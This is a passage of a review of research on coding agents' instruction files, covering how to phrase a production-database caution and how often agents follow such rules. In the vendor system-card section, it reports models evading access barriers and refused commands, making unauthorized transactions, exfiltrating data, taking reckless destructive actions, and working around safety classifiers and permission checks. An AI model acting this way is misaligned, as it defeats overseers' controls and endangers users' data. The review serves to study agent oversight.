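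Teams should also check cautions that a model drafts for them. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared 278 generated passages with what developers had written on the same subjects. They found that 19.4% fully preserved the developers' intent, 61.2% partly preserved it, and 19.4% were missing. Partial matches could keep the general purpose but lose a condition or constraint. For example, dropping "production" from the shop's caution would turn it into a ban on all migrations. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini, which the study used, but checking is still worthwhile because a reviewer can check a sentence in seconds.

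### Prohibitions and positive directions

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend telling agents what not to do instead of what to do. They collected 679 rule files containing 25,532 rules, then ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, changing only the contents of CLAUDE.md between runs.

The researchers first ran each of the 500 tasks three times without rules. They kept the 58 that the agent solved once or twice, since tasks it always or never solved would show little about whether rules made a difference. They then ran four experiments totaling 3,544 runs.

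| What varied | Tasks | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | 58 | 50.0% without rules; 56.9% to 63.8% with seven kinds of rule file |
| Number of rules, from 0 to 50 | 58 | 59% to 67%, with no significant difference |
| Type of rule, ten of each | 58 | Tool and process 63.8%, mixed 62.1%, safety 60.3%, code style 56.9%, architecture 53.4% |
| One rule removed from a set of 18 | 35 | 65.7% with all 18; removals changed this by up to 20 points |

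In the first experiment, three randomly chosen rule files and a set of carefully chosen rules both scored 63.8%. Rules for the wrong kind of project did about as well as rules for the right kind. Even a file with its sentences shuffled reached 56.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having any instructions at all puts the model into a more careful mode, and they advise developers not to spend effort on wording.

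The evidence for any benefit is weak. None of the seven comparisons with the no-rules condition was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues rely instead on all seven favoring the rules, which they say would happen by chance with a probability of 0.008. But that calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, and all seven use the same baseline of one run per task. When they measured the no-rules condition again for the second experiment, the agent solved 60.3% of tasks, averaged over three runs. That is well within the range of results with rule files, so a first baseline that was low by chance could explain much of the apparent gain.

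The claim about prohibitions comes from the fourth experiment. Removing "Do not refactor unrelated code or add unnecessary features" lowered the success rate by 20 points, or seven of the 35 tasks. Three fewer tasks succeeded without the rule against new dependencies, and two fewer without the rule against changing unrelated files. Performance rose by more than five points when the researchers removed instructions to read the tests, follow the code style, handle edge cases or preserve backward compatibility. The other 11 rules, including two prohibitions, made little difference.

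The three helpful rules were all prohibitions, and the four harmful ones were all positive directions. The probability of such a clean split by chance is 0.029, but this result depends on counting only changes above five points. With a threshold of ten points the probability is 0.25, and a test without a threshold gives about 0.13. The third experiment doesn't support the claim either, since safety rules, which the study defines as prohibitions, did slightly worse than rules about tools and process.

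Zhang and colleagues also tested each rule alone on 17 tasks that the agent normally solved. The rule against new dependencies had seemed helpful in the full set, but with only that rule, the agent failed four tasks, compared with about two when rerun without any rules. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the rule helped.

More fundamentally, the study never compared the same rule worded as a prohibition and as a positive instruction. "Do not refactor unrelated code" narrows the job, while "handle edge cases" enlarges it, so the difference in their effects may have nothing to do with the word "not." For the shop, the relevant comparison would be between "Do not run migrations against production" and "Run migrations only against the test database."

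The study also measured whether agents solved tasks, not whether they followed the rules, so an agent that ran a migration against production and then passed the tests would have counted as a success. Even if random rules make an agent more careful, it can't learn from them which database is live. The advice not to bother with wording therefore shouldn't be applied to cautions.

Huang and colleagues found that models broke prohibitions slightly less often than requirements. This finding is more relevant to obedience, and it gives the shop no reason to avoid "do not." The shop can keep the prohibition in the caution and add what the agent should do instead.

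### Emphasis, reasons and alternatives

Writing a rule down seems to matter, especially when the existing code does the opposite. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested two coding conventions in a project where all six existing examples went against them. Two models adopted the new convention in none of 60 runs without guidance, 38 of 60 when given a code example, and 59 of 60 when given a written rule. In a separate test, the rule worked in all 60 runs when placed in the task description and in all 60 when placed in an instruction file. These rules covered how to write code and did not tell an agent to refrain from an action. Still, if the shop's repository contains old scripts that migrate production automatically, these results are a reason to state the new policy outright rather than rely on agents to infer it from a newer script.

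There is much less evidence on emphasis. Zarzycki counted capitalized emphasis and found that projects that use more of it write slightly fewer rules about agents' typical failures. This doesn't show whether "IMPORTANT" or "NEVER" changes what an agent does, and Zarzycki describes the effects of emphasis and of stated reasons as open questions. It seems sensible to reserve capitals for one or two dangers, because emphasizing every line makes none of them stand out.

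In the census, 74.0% of directives had no explanation. Although 82.9% of projects explained at least one directive, only 10.8% cited an incident or other evidence. A reason might help an agent apply a caution to a case its author did not foresee. For example, if the shop explains that production holds live customer records, an agent has grounds to avoid running a direct SQL command there as well as the migration script. The reason also helps future maintainers decide whether they still need the caution.

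The evidence for naming an alternative is better, though indirect. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without instruction files. Agents used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. Projects that mention uv are usually those that use it, which explains some of the gap. But agents also used repository-specific tools more often with the file than without it on the same tasks. So an agent is more likely to use a safe migration command if the file names it, although the study did not test whether the agent would then avoid the dangerous one.

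Kearns recommends the same approach from experience. "Do not edit generated files" works only if the agent knows which files are generated, so a better version names the folder, the source file to edit instead, and the command that regenerates the output. Zarzycki found at least one vague directive in 40.5% of projects, though only 3.5% of all directives were vague.

Exact limits also seem to matter. According to a review Yan cites, the rate of actions outside a task's permitted scope rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when researchers removed the one sentence stating that scope. This suggests that a single clear sentence can restrain an agent, although Yan reports the finding secondhand and it concerns the scope of a task rather than a caution in a repository file.

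*AgentGuard* (2026), a system that derives rules from records of agents' past mistakes, offers a useful checklist. Each rule has fields for when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exception, what to do instead, and the stage of the work at which to apply the rule. The alternative must be the smallest change that avoids the harm and still completes the task. The shop's original caution has a prohibition and a rough alternative, but no statement of what is still allowed. In the census, 54.7% of projects already tied at least one rule to a moment in the workflow, and 53.7% stated an exception.

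### What each extra line costs

A more precise caution is longer, and two studies seem to disagree about how instruction files affect an agent's efficiency. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the files make agents more expensive to run. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that they make agents faster.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of model and harness on 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 from a new benchmark, CTXBench. The CTXBench tasks came from 12 less popular Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent worked with no instruction file, a file generated by a language model, or, on CTXBench, the developers' own file.

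| File | Benchmark | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | SWE-bench | 0.5 points lower | 20% higher |
| Generated | CTXBench | 2 points lower | 23% higher |
| Written by developers | CTXBench | 2.4 points higher | about 19% higher |

The increases in cost were statistically significant, but none of the changes in tasks solved was. Developer-written files did significantly better than generated ones, by about four percentage points. The paper's figures show that developer-written files increased cost by 19% on average, though its text gives 19% as the maximum. GPT-5.2's cost rose 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task.

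*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found that the files did not measurably change whether agents' code was correct. It evaluated 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three repositories.

Lulla and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 small pull requests from ten repositories, with and without the project's own AGENTS.md. The median run took 70 seconds with the file and 99 without it, a reduction of 28.6%. Median output fell by 16.6%, from 2,925 tokens to 2,440. But the median total, including input, rose slightly, from 223,707 tokens to 226,582. The researchers checked 50 results to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt, but did not test whether the code was correct.

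Both results can be true because the studies differed in their tasks and in what they measured. Lulla and colleagues limited pull requests to 100 changed lines and five files, while the average CTXBench change was 119 lines and the largest was 1,973. On a small task, a file that explains where things are may save an agent a large share of its work. In a small Agentic AI Foundation experiment that Kearns describes, for example, two of the five runs without an AGENTS.md on the harder task spent time getting oriented or ran an unrequested production build. None of the five runs with the file did either.

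On larger tasks, the instructions can add more work than they save. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents with instruction files ran more tests, searched more files and reasoned more. Lulla and colleagues didn't check correctness, so some of their faster runs may also have been less thorough. The studies used different tasks, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

What an instruction requires probably matters more than its length. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relation between a file's length and either cost or success. But when they removed the testing section from generated files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% on CTXBench and 16% on SWE-bench, with no significant change in the number of tasks solved. The database caution doesn't require any tests or searches in an ordinary session, so it should add little direct cost beyond its own tokens.

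Vendors still advise keeping the text that loads in every session short, according to *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), which summarizes their guides. This advice is consistent with the finding that success did not fall with up to 50 rules, since extra rules might still make an agent less likely to follow each one.

### Secure-coding rules

Secure-coding rules aim to prevent vulnerabilities in the code an agent writes. Testing whether they work is harder than testing whether an agent avoids a named command, because the tester has to find tasks where agents write vulnerable code without the rules, then show that adding the rules reduces the vulnerabilities.

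Dhuri's preregistered test of a rules file included automatic checks for certain kinds of security bug. The checks found no real bugs of these kinds with or without the file, so the test couldn't show whether the file reduces them. It does suggest that a generic rule against a well-known mistake may add little when the agent already avoids it.

Gloaguen and colleagues left security for future work, but noted earlier research in which changes to the prompt affected the security of generated code. Rules in an instruction file could plausibly affect it too. Until a team has measured such an effect, project-specific rules seem the most likely to have one. If a project has a function that safely builds database queries from user input, a rule that names the function and the folder where agents should use it gives them information that "prevent SQL injection" does not.

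A team that adopts ready-made secure-coding rules should check what evidence comes with them. Dhuri argues that anyone who presents a rules file as a security control should cite a measurement or recommend a gate, which is a fixed check outside the model.

### The database caution, rewritten

The original caution, "Do not run migrations against the production database. Ask a maintainer first," is clear to someone who works at the shop. An agent may not know which database is production or whether the rule covers direct SQL. "Ask a maintainer first" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the agent runs the migration after getting approval or that a maintainer runs it. A more precise version could look like this, with invented names for the shop's commands and variables:

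```
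## Production database

Do not change the production database (the one in `PROD_DATABASE_URL`) with `make migrate`, direct SQL or any other tool. It holds live customer records, and a bad migration can destroy them.

You may run migrations on the local test database with
`make migrate-test` without asking.

If a task needs a production migration, write and test it, leave it
unapplied, and list it in your final message under "Needs a maintainer".
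That counts as finishing the task. A maintainer named in MAINTAINERS.md
will run it.
```

| Change | Basis |
|---|---|
| Keeps "Do not" | Weak evidence from Huang and colleagues. No study above compared the same rule in both forms. |
| Covers direct SQL and other tools | Judgment, with some support from the secondhand result on scope that Yan cites. |
| Identifies the production database | Judgment, in line with the advice from Kearns. |
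| Gives a reason | Judgment. Zarzycki describes the effect of reasons as open. |
| Names a safe command | Indirect evidence. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents use the tools that a file mentions. |
| States that test migrations need no approval | Judgment, to prevent an agent from reading the ban too broadly. |
| Replaces "ask first" with a line in the final message | Inference from Yang and colleagues, whose agents added a required disclosure far more often than they declined work or left a step to a person. |
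| Counts an unapplied migration as finished work | Judgment, meant to remove the agent's reason to run it. |
| Uses no capitals for emphasis | Judgment. The effect of emphasis is also open. |

The new version has about 90 words, compared with 12 in the original. The median project in the census had 818 words of instructions in total, so this much detail is reasonable for a danger that could destroy customer records, but not for every preference. If the shop needs to shorten the note, it could move the explanation of the risk to docs/migrations.md. The root file should keep the ban, the name of the database and the instruction to leave the migration for a maintainer.

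## How often agents follow the instructions in these files

Benchmarks such as RepoComplianceBench measure compliance with a few chosen rules on tasks that researchers set. The broadest evidence from ordinary projects comes from *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026), which compared 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits that agents made in 268 public repositories. On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. They followed most instructions either every time or never, so few instructions had compliance rates near that average.

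### From 14,902 statements to 2,053 checks

Voria and colleagues took the instruction files from the collection that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues published in 2025, and the commits from AIDev, a dataset of agent-written pull requests. They matched each commit to the version of the instruction file in force when the agent made it. They kept only commits with clear signs of an agent's authorship, such as a bot account. The agents were GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. Given the age of the file collection, vendors have probably since replaced the models that made most of the commits.

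A small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. The researchers then narrowed these down to the ones they could check.

| Stage | Instructions left | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted from the files | 14,902 | 100% |
| Stated outright, not implied by an example or context | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Also describes a concrete action | 8,726 | 58.6% |
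| Also checkable from what a commit contains | 6,552 | 44.0% |
| Has an acceptable checking script | 4,123 | 27.7% |
| Applies to at least one commit in the dataset | 2,053 | 13.8% |

The model was least accurate at judging whether a commit could show if an agent had followed an instruction. One researcher checked 84 files by hand and found that only 27.7% of their instructions met all three criteria in the second to fourth rows, compared with 44.0% in the whole collection. So perhaps a third of the 6,552 instructions didn't belong in the study.

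### How a script judges a commit

Each instruction needed a small program to check whether a commit followed it. Voria and colleagues had a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, write ten candidate scripts per instruction, along with ten pairs of made-up commits, one obeying the instruction and one breaking it. The researchers accepted a script if it handled at least two pairs correctly and at least one other script succeeded on mostly the same pairs. They settled on this low bar after a trial run in which requiring identical results left almost no instruction with a script.

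An accepted script receives the full text of the changed files before and after the commit, along with the commit message and branch name. For example, a script for the rule that migrations are append-only could compare the two versions of each file in the migrations folder and fail the commit if an existing file had changed.

Many scripts look for a violation and pass the commit if they find none. A script for a rule about Python names would then pass a commit that only edits a YAML file, even though that commit is no evidence of whether the agent follows the rule. Of the 4,123 accepted scripts, 2,569 passed a commit with nothing relevant in it. Voria and colleagues therefore ran each script only on commits that touched the same types of file as its test pairs, which left 18,594 combinations of instruction and commit. For each instruction, they calculated the share of its commits that passed,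 then averaged those shares so that every instruction counted equally, however many commits it had.

### Always or never

Agents followed 1,116 of the 2,053 instructions (54.4%) in every commit checked, 766 (37.3%) in none, and 171 (8.3%) in some but not all. Voria and colleagues describe this pattern as closer to all-or-nothing than gradual. The median compliance rate per instruction was 100%.

If the pattern is real, it makes more sense for a team reviewing its own file to check every rule on a few commits than a few rules on many. Suppose someone at the web shop picks three rules from AGENTS.md at random and checks whether recent commits follow them. If agents never follow 37.3% of the rules, each pick has a 62.7% chance of missing that group. The chance that all three miss it is 0.627 cubed, or about 25%, and the reviewer might then conclude that the file works. Checking seven rules would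 lower that chance to about 4%, but would still reveal little about the rules left unchecked.

The table shows the eight largest categories, along with security.

| Category | Instructions checked | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
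| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% | 100% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% | 98.7% |
| All categories | 2,053 | 59.8% | 100% |

Agents followed instructions about implementation details more often than instructions about testing, and this was the only difference between categories that held throughout the analysis. In the full data, agents also followed instructions about development process, such as commit formatting and branching, significantly less often than instructions in three other categories. That result disappeared when the researchers excluded instructions with fewer than three commits, which left only 14 of the 50.

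The security figure is the most relevant to cautions and one of the least reliable. The files contained 118 explicit security instructions that described a concrete action, but only 18 were left after the remaining steps, so the 95% margin of error on the mean is about 24 percentage points either way. Security instructions still follow the same split, because the mean and median together imply that ten of the 18 had compliance rates above 97% and the other eight averaged below 9%.

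Copilot complied with 66.0% of its instructions on average, Claude Code with 52.2% and Codex with 51.2%. Copilot's lead over Claude Code was small but held up when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. Its lead over Codex did not, partly because the study had only 117 Codex instructions. The agents worked in different repositories and languages, under files with different mixes of rules, so the comparison doesn't show that Copilot is better at following instructions.

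### How much of the split is real

Part of the split arises because many instructions applied to very few commits. The median was three, and 540 instructions applied to just one, so the compliance rate for those 540 had to be 0% or 100%. But the split remained when Voria and colleagues excluded these cases. Among instructions with at least three commits, 87.3% were still at one extreme or the other, and among those with at least five, 86.2% were. If agents had followed every instruction at random 60% of the time, about 72% of instructions with exactly three commits would have been followed in some commits but not others.

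Errors in the scripts are a more serious problem. One of the researchers reviewed 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented their instruction. A faulty script will often give the same wrong result on every commit, which produces a rate of exactly 0% or 100% whatever the agent does. If the same share of the 2,053 scripts used in the results is faulty, about 590 are. These could explain a large part of the 766 instructions that agents supposedly never follow, but probably not all of them, because some faulty scripts will have passed every commit instead.

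The most common fault was treating an example as a requirement. If a file says to name tests after the module, "for example test_orders.py," a script with this fault might fail every commit that lacks a file named test_orders.py.

The scripts also check whole files, because they don't receive a list of the lines that changed. So one old violation in a long file can fail every commit that touches it, even if the agent's own lines contain none.

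| Source of error | Effect on measured compliance |
|---|---|
| The script passes a commit that has nothing to check | Raises it |
| Older compliant text hides the agent's new violation | Raises it |
| The script treats an example as a requirement | Lowers it |
| The file already contained a violation | Lowers it |
| The script accepts only one of several valid ways to comply | Lowers it |

Voria and colleagues describe their non-compliance figure as a minimum, because scripts that pass irrelevant commits can only make agents look more compliant. But the last three errors in the table can make agents look less compliant. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that they cannot estimate the net effect, so the true average could be above or below 59.8%.

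Compliance also doesn't show that the instruction caused the behavior. The study didn't test the same projects without the instruction, and Huang and colleagues found that models do better on rules that match their habits. A project might be able to delete some of the instructions that agents always follow without changing how the agents behave. Habit could also help explain the split, since an agent that ignores an instruction and works as usual will either consistently comply with it or consistently break it.

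### Why a forbidden command leaves no trace

The step that removed uncheckable instructions cut an especially large share of the rules about commands, reducing the "build and run" category from 767 instructions to 189. Voria and colleagues give the example of "run the linter," which is clear but leaves nothing in the files to show whether the agent did it.

A ban on a command is at least as hard to check. Suppose two agents at the shop each write a migration that adds a missing column. One leaves it for a maintainer and the other applies it to production, but both commit the same file with the same message. The commits are identical because Git records files, not the commands the agents ran. The rewritten caution has the agent list the migration under "Needs a maintainer" in its final message to the developer, but the scripts don't receive that message either.

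The study therefore provides almost no evidence about the shop's caution. About four in five of the instructions it checked concerned implementation details, testing or documentation. The 59.8% figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of the chance that an agent will stay away from the production database. To find out what an agent did there, a team needs the session's command log or the database's own records.

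### Following every rule at once

*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) logged every message and tool call while agents worked on 217 tasks in the Claude Code, Kilo and Droid harnesses. Its 7,098 yes-or-no checks, an average of about 33 per task, covered the system prompt, the user's requests, tool descriptions and project files such as CLAUDE.md.

GPT-5.1 drafted the checks from the logs of a reference agent, and three language models judged whether each agent passed them. In a human audit, over 95% of the sampled checks were objective and had a clear yes-or-no answer. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, though the scores they gave differed by a few points.

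The first two columns of figures below come from the main tasks. The last two come from 32 extra tasks, each with one deliberate contradiction between two sources of instructions.

| Model | Checks passed | Tasks with every check passed | Followed project file over system prompt | Followed project file over user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 28.1% | 11.8% | 33.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9% | 18.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
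| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 14.7% | 5.6% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 14.7% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.1% | 13.0% | 33.3% | 17.4% |
| ChatGLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 12.7% | 22.2% | 13.6% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 80.3% | 9.8% | 38.9% | 9.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 79.8% | 9.7% | 16.7% | 4.3% |

All eight models date from 2025, and vendors have released newer ones since. The first two columns differ partly because an agent that passes most checks will still usually fail at least one of 33. But the gap is smaller than it would be if failures were independent of one another. In that case, Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed all 33 checks in fewer than 1% of tasks. It passed them all in 28.1%, because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. This is consistent with uneven compliance, although Voria and colleagues found the unevenness between instructions rather than between tasks.

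Many of the checks behind the higher success rate, around 80% to 86% per check, concern the harness's own instructions, such as how to call a tool, and a model may well have practiced those in training. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that agents obey instruction files more often than the field study suggests.

When instructions conflicted, every model usually followed the system prompt or the user over the project file. The percentages are rough because there were so few tasks, but the pattern matches the instruction hierarchy. A developer's direct request or a conflicting system prompt will therefore probably override the shop's caution.

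Ding and colleagues also told four of the models which checks they had failed and had them try again. The share of tasks in which a model passed every check rose by 7 to 17 percentage points, but each model still failed at least one check in more than half of the tasks.

### What vendors report about restraint

Vendors publish a system card with a new model to report its safety tests. Several cards from 2026 include tests of whether a model respects a refusal, an access restriction or an approval requirement. These tests are closer to the shop's concern than tests of code style rules are, although the restrictions come from the environment, the harness or the vendor's policy rather than a repository's instruction file.

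OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the model had just hit a barrier during office work, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In a second test, a model that reviews risky commands in Codex had just refused one. Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did.

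OpenAI designed both tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have been trained on them. It ran the tests without its usual safeguards, and the barriers in the first test were mostly low-stakes. Even so, 19% is high enough to matter at the shop, because an agent that can't get into the test database might look for other credentials and find the ones for production.

A third set of tests is the closest match to the instruction "Ask a maintainer first." OpenAI put models in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software, and gave them tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran the tests with and without a written confirmation policy listing the actions that required the user's approval.

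| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

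The written policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four fifths. It made little difference for Astra, which rarely misbehaved without it. Sol's result is much better than those from Yang and colleagues, whose agents almost never left a reserved step to a person. One likely reason is that OpenAI trains its models to follow this kind of policy, as it describes doing for Astra, whereas nobody has trained a model on the shop's AGENTS.md. The approval steps also interrupted a task only briefly, while the reserved step in the other study was often the task itself.

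OpenAI also simulated Astra's behavior on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehavior, which OpenAI describes as very rare overall. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, which the shop's caution is meant to prevent. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Astra, which these results don't cover.

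The cards for older models show that progress has not been steady. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits, so it trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits. It later found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

Anthropic uses "reckless" for actions that ignore common sense or stated safety limits, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a guide to one of its system cards. Anthropic reported substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions from Claude Opus 4.8 than from Opus 4.7. In June 2026, it found that Mythos 5 still sometimes took such actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model was aware it was crossing a line. If that is right,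 a clearer warning would not have prevented those cases. All three models now have successors.

The most recent of these Anthropic findings concern Mythos 5.1, from September 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its replacement on 9 November. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting subagents with those checks turned off. The monitored completions include many in which the model had no restriction to break, so this figure doesn't imply a compliance rate above 99.99%.

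Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. This weakens any safety note that makes an exception for approved actions. Under the shop's original wording, a new hire could type "a maintainer already approved this" and the agent might go ahead. The rewritten version is safer in this respect because it has the agent leave every production migration unapplied, even an approved one.

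## How file structure and session length affect compliance

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested developers' common advice to keep instruction files short, put the important rule at the top and make sure no two files disagree. Changing one feature of the file at a time over 1,650 Claude Code sessions made no detectable difference to compliance. The number of functions the agent had already written in a session did seem to matter, although the headline figure for that result should be interpreted with caution.

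### A harmless marker as the target

Each test file required every new or modified function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`, and gave an internal audit system as the reason. The comment has no effect on the code, and a script can check for it. In McMillan's sessions with no instruction file, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment, so compliance in the other sessions must come from the instruction. Voria and colleagues could not establish that instructions caused compliance in real projects.

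Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small web app template, with 50 sessions for each version of the file. They covered five tasks, from adding a one-function status page to building a login system or an analytics dashboard. Smaller sets of sessions used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, or a larger codebase called Umami. The sessions produced 16,050 functions in total.

| Feature | Versions tested | Functions with the marker | Evidence |
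|---|---|---|---|
| File size | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% | Supports no effect |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% | No effect detected |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two nested files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% | No effect detected |
| Contradicting line in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% | Supports no effect |

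The last column separates two kinds of null result. A study can fail to find an effect because there is none, or because it has too little data to detect one. McMillan used Bayes factors to tell these apart for file size and the contradicting line. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit "no effect" and a range of possible effects. The data favored no effect by about 10 to 1 for file size and 19 to 1 for the contradicting line. Those ratios depend on which effects the researcher considers plausible beforehand, but they stayed above 4 to 1 under every assumption McMillan tried.

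The results for position and number of files have no such support. Agents used the marker 5.9 percentage points less often when the rule was on the last line than when it was on line 2, and 6.0 points less often when the project had nested files. McMillan says the study rules out effects larger than about six points, but that seems too strong. Each drop has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the true drop could be nearly 12 points. Putting a caution near the top takes no extra effort and might help a little.

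Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file, on the grounds that longer files reduce adherence. In these results, however, agents followed the marker rule about as often in a 500-line file as in a 25-line one. Much longer files could still reduce compliance.

The contradiction result is easier to misread. The opposing line was a general style preference for keeping comments out of function bodies. The marker rule was specific and came with a reason, so an agent could treat it as an exception. If one of the web shop's files prohibited production migrations and another told agents to run them, neither would be an obvious exception to the other, so the team should still remove such conflicts.

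The task affected compliance far more than the file's layout did. Agents marked 71.3% of functions when building the dashboard but only 45.1% when reworking an existing sidebar, although the two tasks involved similar numbers of functions. The sidebar was the only task that mainly changed existing code, but the two tasks differed in many other ways. With the reference version of the file, compliance was 67.7% for Sonnet 4.6, 54.9% for Opus 4.6, and 56.7% for Sonnet 4.6 on Umami, so the rate in one project is a poor guide to the rate in another.

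An agent's acknowledgment of the rule was also a poor predictor of compliance. In the 9.7% of sessions where the agent explicitly mentioned the rule, it still left the marker off 28% of functions.

### Fewer markers later in the session

The largest effect McMillan reports is that of the order in which an agent wrote its functions. With each additional function, the odds that the agent included the marker fell by 5.6% on average (odds ratio 0.944).

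Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a compliance rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If an agent starts at 80% and each function multiplies its odds by 0.944, its odds after ten functions are 4 × 0.944¹⁰, or about 2.25 to 1, which is a compliance rate of 69%. After twenty functions, the rate is about 56%. The decline was steepest on the dashboard task, with an odds ratio of 0.831. At that ratio, the agent's compliance rate would fall from 80% to about 39% in ten functions.

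This calculation produces a smooth curve, but the agents' compliance did not follow one. McMillan noticed the pattern while analyzing the data and had not planned to test it, so it needs to be replicated. The login task showed no overall linear decline (the odds ratio was 1.005). Much of the loss came early. About two-thirds of the sessions with the rule had at least one omission, and the first typically came at the fourth function. After that first omission, agents still marked 55.0% of functions, so they had not simply forgotten the rule.

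Compliance appeared to recover late in the session, partly because agents had moved on to different files. They marked functions in page and layout files at a consistently high rate, but in component files, which hold the reusable parts of a page, the rate kept falling on two of the three longer tasks.

| Task | Functions 1–3 | Functions 4–15 | Functions 16–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidebar | 66% | 35% | 24% |
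| Dashboard | 98% | 66% | 14% |
| Login system | 90% | 55% | 84% |

*Share of functions in component files with the marker.*

Some of the decline may also reflect the kinds of function agents were writing rather than how long they had been working, if they tend to write certain kinds later in a session. McMillan's data can't separate the two effects. Compliance also fell with Opus 4.6 and on Umami, so the decline is probably not specific to one model or codebase.

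The 56% can't be applied to the shop's database caution, because the marker rule adds a step to every function, whereas the caution is a restraint that may matter only once in a session. The result still shows that an agent may stop following the file after its first few steps.

Other studies of long sessions have mixed results. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks that span several user requests, found that compliance fell much less over successive turns for rules in repository policy files than for rules in the user's messages. This supports putting a lasting caution in the file rather than in a message. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) studied an agent that helps people reflect, and found that 82% of its replies kept to a length limit early in a session, compared with 62% after the fifteenth turn. *ContextEcho* (2026) used 57 real Claude Code and Codex sessions and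 found that how models respond can drift over a long session, but it did not measure whether they still followed rules.

### Policies of up to 124 pages

McMillan tested one trivial rule in a fairly short file. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work in simulated companies whose handbooks ran from 20 to 124 pages. The 65 tasks cover finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. A typical request is to deal with the day's unread emails according to the handbook.

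Experts wrote ten base handbooks. Each task changes important details, such as who may approve a dismissal or how long a lab result stays valid, so an agent can't rely on a version it has seen before. Programs check the resulting files, emails and calendars against an average of 12.7 criteria per task. Just over a quarter of the criteria check that the agent did nothing prohibited. A trial passes only if it meets every criterion.

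The researchers tested 30 configurations of 20 models, running each task four times. Claude Fable 5 with maximum reasoning did best, passing 36.2% of trials. The best configuration from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5%, and the weakest configuration passed 0.8%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

As in OctoBench, requiring every check to pass understates how well agents follow individual rules. Allowing one missed criterion raised Claude Opus 4.8's best score from 21.9% to about 46%. But Panavas and colleagues note that the missed criterion was often an important control, such as an approval step.

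They read through failed runs and found four recurring patterns:

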